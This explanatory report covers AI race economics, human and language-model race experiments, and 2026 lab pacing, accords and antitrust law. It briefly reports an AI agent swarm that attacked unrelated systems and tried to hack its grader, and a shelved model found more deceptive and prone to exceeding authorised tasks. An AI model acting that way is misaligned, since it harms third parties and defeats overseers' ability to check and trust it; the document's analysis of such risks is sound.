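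Faster safety research makes restraint easier, since firms that keep to a safe pace give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms would stop racing at much lower levels of danger. But firms may not start pacing themselves if capabilities are already far beyond the safe level, because the leader would have to wait too long for safety research to catch up.

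These calculations include only the danger to the firms' own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. A disaster could therefore do great harm to society and still leave the firms in the racing region, if they think it unlikely to put them out of business.

### Two kinds of transparency

Firms can sustain a safe pace in the middle region by each threatening to race if the other firm does, much as firms might keep prices high by threatening a price war. The threat works only if they notice soon enough that a rival has started racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also considered firms that can see a rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them.

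With the earlier rates, a danger of 0.8, a discount rate of 3, and the value of mutual pacing set at 100, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give a firm that secretly starts racing about 89 if its rival notices at once and 109 if its rival never does. Racing secretly is better for the firm than pacing if the delay is longer than about 0.35 of the model's time units, because by then the firm has built a lead that its rival cannot close. The firms can't sustain pacing in the low-danger region, however short the delay, but they can above the upper cutoff, however long it is. Once capabilities are hidden, though, mutual racing is also a possible outcome at every level of danger, at least under the less demanding definition of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use for this case.

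Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as the AI testing group METR, could shorten the delay before rivals see a lab's progress by revealing it before deployment. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, but in their model each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond later. A leader that learns a rival is close therefore has a reason to cut corners, and nobody can punish it for doing so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, so the prospect of being seen can deter them from speeding up.

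Real disclosure would show a lab both how close its rivals are and whether they have broken a mutual slowdown. Public tests already show roughly how the leading labs' released models compare, so Armstrong's effect is probably largely present today. To trust one another's restraint, labs would need to see internal models and plans, which are better hidden. More openness about these would probably help if the labs were trying to slow down together, but it could make things worse if they were not.

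### Races in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step. An unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and always paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

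The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, but it could lose all its earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A company that finished behind received no prize but faced no risk of a setback.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured by a separate test, did not predict unsafe choices either.

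They then looked for other patterns and found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The estimated effect is 0.607 in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 65%. Each step ahead of the rival lowered the log-odds by 0.296, so being one step behind rather than level would raise a 50% chance to about 57%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The estimate applies when both players had just chosen safe development, and it barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). It was not significant in an analysis that left out the participants' first choices. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the pattern reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again. The response to a rival's last move is better supported, although the researchers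 found that pattern after the fact too and warn that it may not be causal.

The experiment also left out the shared catastrophe that the results of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh depend on. A participant's unsafe choices could ruin only that participant, so the findings show how people respond to a competitor who takes risks, but not whether they would hold back to avoid a disaster that hurt everyone.

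In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development 33% of the time, compared with 56% for the human participants. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on its position in the race, while Claude Sonnet 5's depended most on its rival's last move.

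The researchers also ran 180 races with more than two players, using two small OpenAI models:

| Number of players | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. Pham and colleagues caution that adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the races can't isolate the effect of having more players. They also had no matching two-player races for comparison.

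With neutral instructions, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33.1% of the time when it was last and 19.7% when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were much closer, at 86.5% and 83.6%. When the researchers described GPT-5-nano's company as run by a risk-taker, the model chose unsafe development less often when last (50.2%) than when leading (63.2%). They suspect this is because a player that keeps choosing unsafe development moves faster and so tends to be in front.

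These races are weak evidence of how real labs behave. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised a model's rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than rank or the number of players did. The models may also have failed to follow the game. In a separate check, a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

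### From many labs to three, and from three to one

| Model | From five labs to three | From three labs to one |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, with all capabilities known | Risk falls from 67% to 53% | Risk falls to zero |
| Han and colleagues | The range in which developers are unsafe against their common interest shrinks | No race remains |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Less of a fixed pool goes to speed, and the risk falls | The same incentives point towards more safety |
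| Gan | Takeoff lengthens from 14.6 to 18 months, and the risk falls from 81% to 75% | Takeoff lengthens to 69 months, and the risk falls to 6% |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Not covered, since there are only two firms | A lone firm can't get stuck in a race it would rather avoid, but may still go fast if the danger is low |

In these models, an oligopoly of three labs is only modestly safer than a more crowded frontier if the labs race. Its main advantage may be that three labs could agree on a common rule, or watch one another closely enough to hold back, more easily than ten could. That advantage matters only if they do so. In Gan's calculation, three labs under a common rule face the same 6% risk as a single lab, so society would not need a monopoly to get the slower pace.

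The case for a single lab also rests on generous assumptions. In Armstrong's model, a lone team is perfectly safe because safety measures only slow it down, and without rivals it has no need for speed. In Gan's model, a lone lab knows how dangerous its research is and chooses accordingly. A real monopolist might underestimate the danger or neglect safety to save money, with no rival to expose its mistakes. In commercial aviation, how firmly regulators acted seems to have mattered more than the number of aircraft manufacturers.

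Competition can also improve some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studied companies that build products on one supplier's model and lose money when the model gives customers bad advice or offensive answers. Competition generally led these companies to invest more in safety than would have maximised their combined profits, because a safer product had lower costs and could take sales from rivals. The sole supplier might invest too little because it did not receive the full benefit. The study excluded catastrophic risks, where customers may not notice the danger in time.

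The number of labs in these models includes every developer that could win the race, but forecasts of three to five frontier labs usually leave out Chinese developers. If the American labs merged into one, Chinese labs a few months behind would still give it a reason to hurry. Merging three American labs would therefore slow development by much less than going from three labs to one does in Gan's calculation, unless Chinese developers fell too far behind to compete or accepted the same limits.

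## What the leading labs did about pacing in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited that decision in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves far less than a rule for every lab would, which may be one reason for a lab to drop such commitments.

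Seven months later, the heads of four leading labs said they favoured pacing, or deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Their actions after that are an early test of whether such a small group of rivals can restrain itself.

### From the employees' letter to a legislative plan

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask the labs to stop. By late September the letter had more than 1,300 signers, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

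Anthropic's chief executive went further in mid-September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

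His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

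Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that the labs still faced other pressures to speed up. Supporting the second step required nothing of the labs, because they could not take it without legal permission that they did not have.

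In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

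Amodei also described how safety practices can spread without a law or an agreement. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This method could plausibly spread the use of outside evaluators. It seems less likely to spread slower development, since many researchers also want to work on the most capable models. Amodei acknowledged that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

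### What the White House accord requires

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They include all five of the labs that Epoch AI tracks. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

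1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

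The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It contains no penalties and no limit on how fast a lab may develop or release models. It also does not require companies to publish their audits, so a lab cannot use the accord to check whether a rival is holding back.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". A lab could therefore double its research spending and still comply, as long as its controls worked. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from going faster. Its audits could still reduce danger by making safety research more productive, though in Gan's simulations racing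 labs lose 26% to 34% of that gain by speeding up.

Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, although both build their own models and supply computing to signatories. Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign either. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

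### Did the labs slow down?

OpenAI showed the clearest restraint. On September 28, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

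The decision shows that a leading lab will hold back a model it had planned to sell within weeks. But it is weak evidence of coordination, because OpenAI had good reasons to act alone. A model that deceives its users and ignores limits is a worse product and could expose the company to lawsuits. Basu reports that Altman also said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the day of the accord, though, the company announced products meant to make AI more independent, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

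Google kept releasing models while OpenAI's model was off the market. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was its fourth in seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

However, release dates are a poor measure of pacing. Several of Google's models were versions of the same generation, so four releases did not mean four training runs of the largest size. A lab can also use an unreleased model to speed up its research, or slow its research while selling models it has already finished. Training takes months, so most models released by December probably reflect decisions labs made before Amodei's September call.

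Anthropic's own measures affect development more directly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The company also postponed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

The effect of the 14-day wait depends on how much a new model speeds up research. If researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, and the new one would let them work 1.5 times as fast, they lose a third of the waiting time, or about five days. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 30 days. If the new model made them three times as fast, they would lose about nine days with the 14-day wait and 60 with the 90-day wait. The rule therefore slows research more as AI takes over more of it, which is when Amodei thinks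 a limit matters most.

The pretraining delay is the larger sacrifice. The computing power used in frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year, or about 20% every six weeks. But outsiders can't tell how much of the delay Anthropic chose for safety, because the company was short of computing power, and it can use chips that aren't training a model to serve paying customers.

Anthropic's fast-growing computing contracts don't suggest that it expects to slow down for long. But a lab could buy more chips and use a smaller share of them for research. That share would be a much better measure of pacing than releases or contracts. If it fell clearly at several labs from levels like Anthropic's 60% in 2025, without a shortage to explain the drop, that would be good evidence of restraint.

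### Acting alike and agreeing to

Even if several labs did slow down, a court would consider their motives and contacts. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it allows a company to watch its rivals and decide by itself to copy them. OpenAI could therefore legally delay a training run after reading that Anthropic had delayed one. A promise between the two chief executives to delay would be an agreement, even if they wrote nothing down.

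The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises* (1954) that parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Courts look for signs such as private meetings, or conduct that would harm a company unless its rivals did the same. The best evidence that labs were restraining one another could therefore also help someone suing them.

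Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

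Public support for a proposal is much weaker evidence than a mutual promise, and Altman's pledge to admit evaluators did not limit OpenAI's speed. Public statements can still be risky. In 2006, the FTC took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used an investor call to suggest a price truce to its only rival. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a new rule, so Amodei's campaign for legislation is safer than a private pact.

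The closest precedents for an agreement to hold back technology are two cases against carmakers. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. In the EU, Article 101 of the treaty explicitly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI labs would argue that, unlike the carmakers, they are delaying a source of harm rather than a remedy.

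American courts may not accept that argument. Professional engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let companies argue that competition itself is dangerous. The White House's approval might not protect the accord's signatories either. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Court held that officials' tacit approval gave oil companies no immunity.

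EU law has a broader exception. An agreement can be legal if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pact among all the leading labs might fail the last condition. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, which helps explain Constantin's remark that Europe has nobody to ask for a waiver. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance does not bind the courts.

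### What labs can safely share

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together. The administration was hostile to the request, as the title shows. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reports that the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief had already warned in April against unlawful collaboration.

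The labs may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their safety work. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that existing law leaves them more room than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). One possible route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standards work against the harm to competition. The act could help labs that want to test models together, but it generally does not cover agreements that restrict members' other research, such as caps on one another's training runs.

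A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, but a favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits like the one the four consumers brought. In December 2024 the department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less official guidance.

The legal risk depends heavily on what the labs share and with whom:

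| What the labs do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety research and reports of incidents | Low | Everyone can use them, and they reveal little about future competition |
| Warn one another about security flaws and attacks | Usually low | US agencies said in 2014 that well-designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern |
| Develop common safety tests | Moderate | Tests can help customers, but labs could use them to exclude rivals |
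| Give private plans to an outside evaluator | Moderate | The evaluator must not pass one lab's plans to another |
| Exchange release dates, training plans or research budgets | High | Each lab learns how hard it needs to compete |
| Agree on a maximum training run or a common delay | Highest | The agreement directly limits development |

The information labs would most need in order to trust one another's restraint is also the riskiest for them to exchange. An evaluator could partly solve this problem by publicly reporting only whether each lab had kept its own published commitments. This would make unilateral promises more credible without the labs exchanging plans, but if they negotiated a shared limit on their pace through the evaluator, that would still be an agreement.

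### Would pacing rules protect the incumbents?

A law that set the same limit for every lab would avoid most of these legal problems, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. But it could also benefit the companies that already lead. In December, Axios reported that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping regulation to serve itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they want safety talks to go ahead under a different structure.

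Safety rules often cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If evaluators and audits cost each lab $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a newcomer with $1 billion in revenue would pay 5%. A shared slowdown could also save the incumbents money on research. A lab that cared only about money might therefore support the same rule as one that feared a catastrophe. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown.

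Whether a speed limit would keep the leaders in front depends on how lawmakers write it. If only the most capable model in the industry triggered the waiting period, followers would gain time to catch up. If every lab had to wait before using its own newest model, the gaps between them would probably change little. Exempting small developers whose models are well behind the frontier would reduce the burden on newcomers.

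The main reply to Sacks is that voluntary restraint is likely to fail unless it binds every lab. Anthropic's conduct supports this. It abandoned its promise to pause alone, and its voluntary 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. Google still released new models after OpenAI shelved one. Even if Anthropic's motives are partly commercial, a lab that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to get ahead.

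That reply justifies a binding rule, but it does not justify letting the labs write the rule. Karpf mainly asks who should set the pace. An agency could set the waiting period without adopting Anthropic's numbers. Gan suggests treating research limits and safety standards separately from agreements on prices or output, though Gan's model does not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A narrow law could let labs coordinate on safety while leaving them open to prosecution for fixing prices.

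An American law would still not cover Chinese developers. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls on chips. Those controls would make it easier for American labs to slow down without losing their lead. They would also hold back Chinese developers, which put the most pressure on American labs' prices, so the objection about protecting incumbents applies to export controls too.
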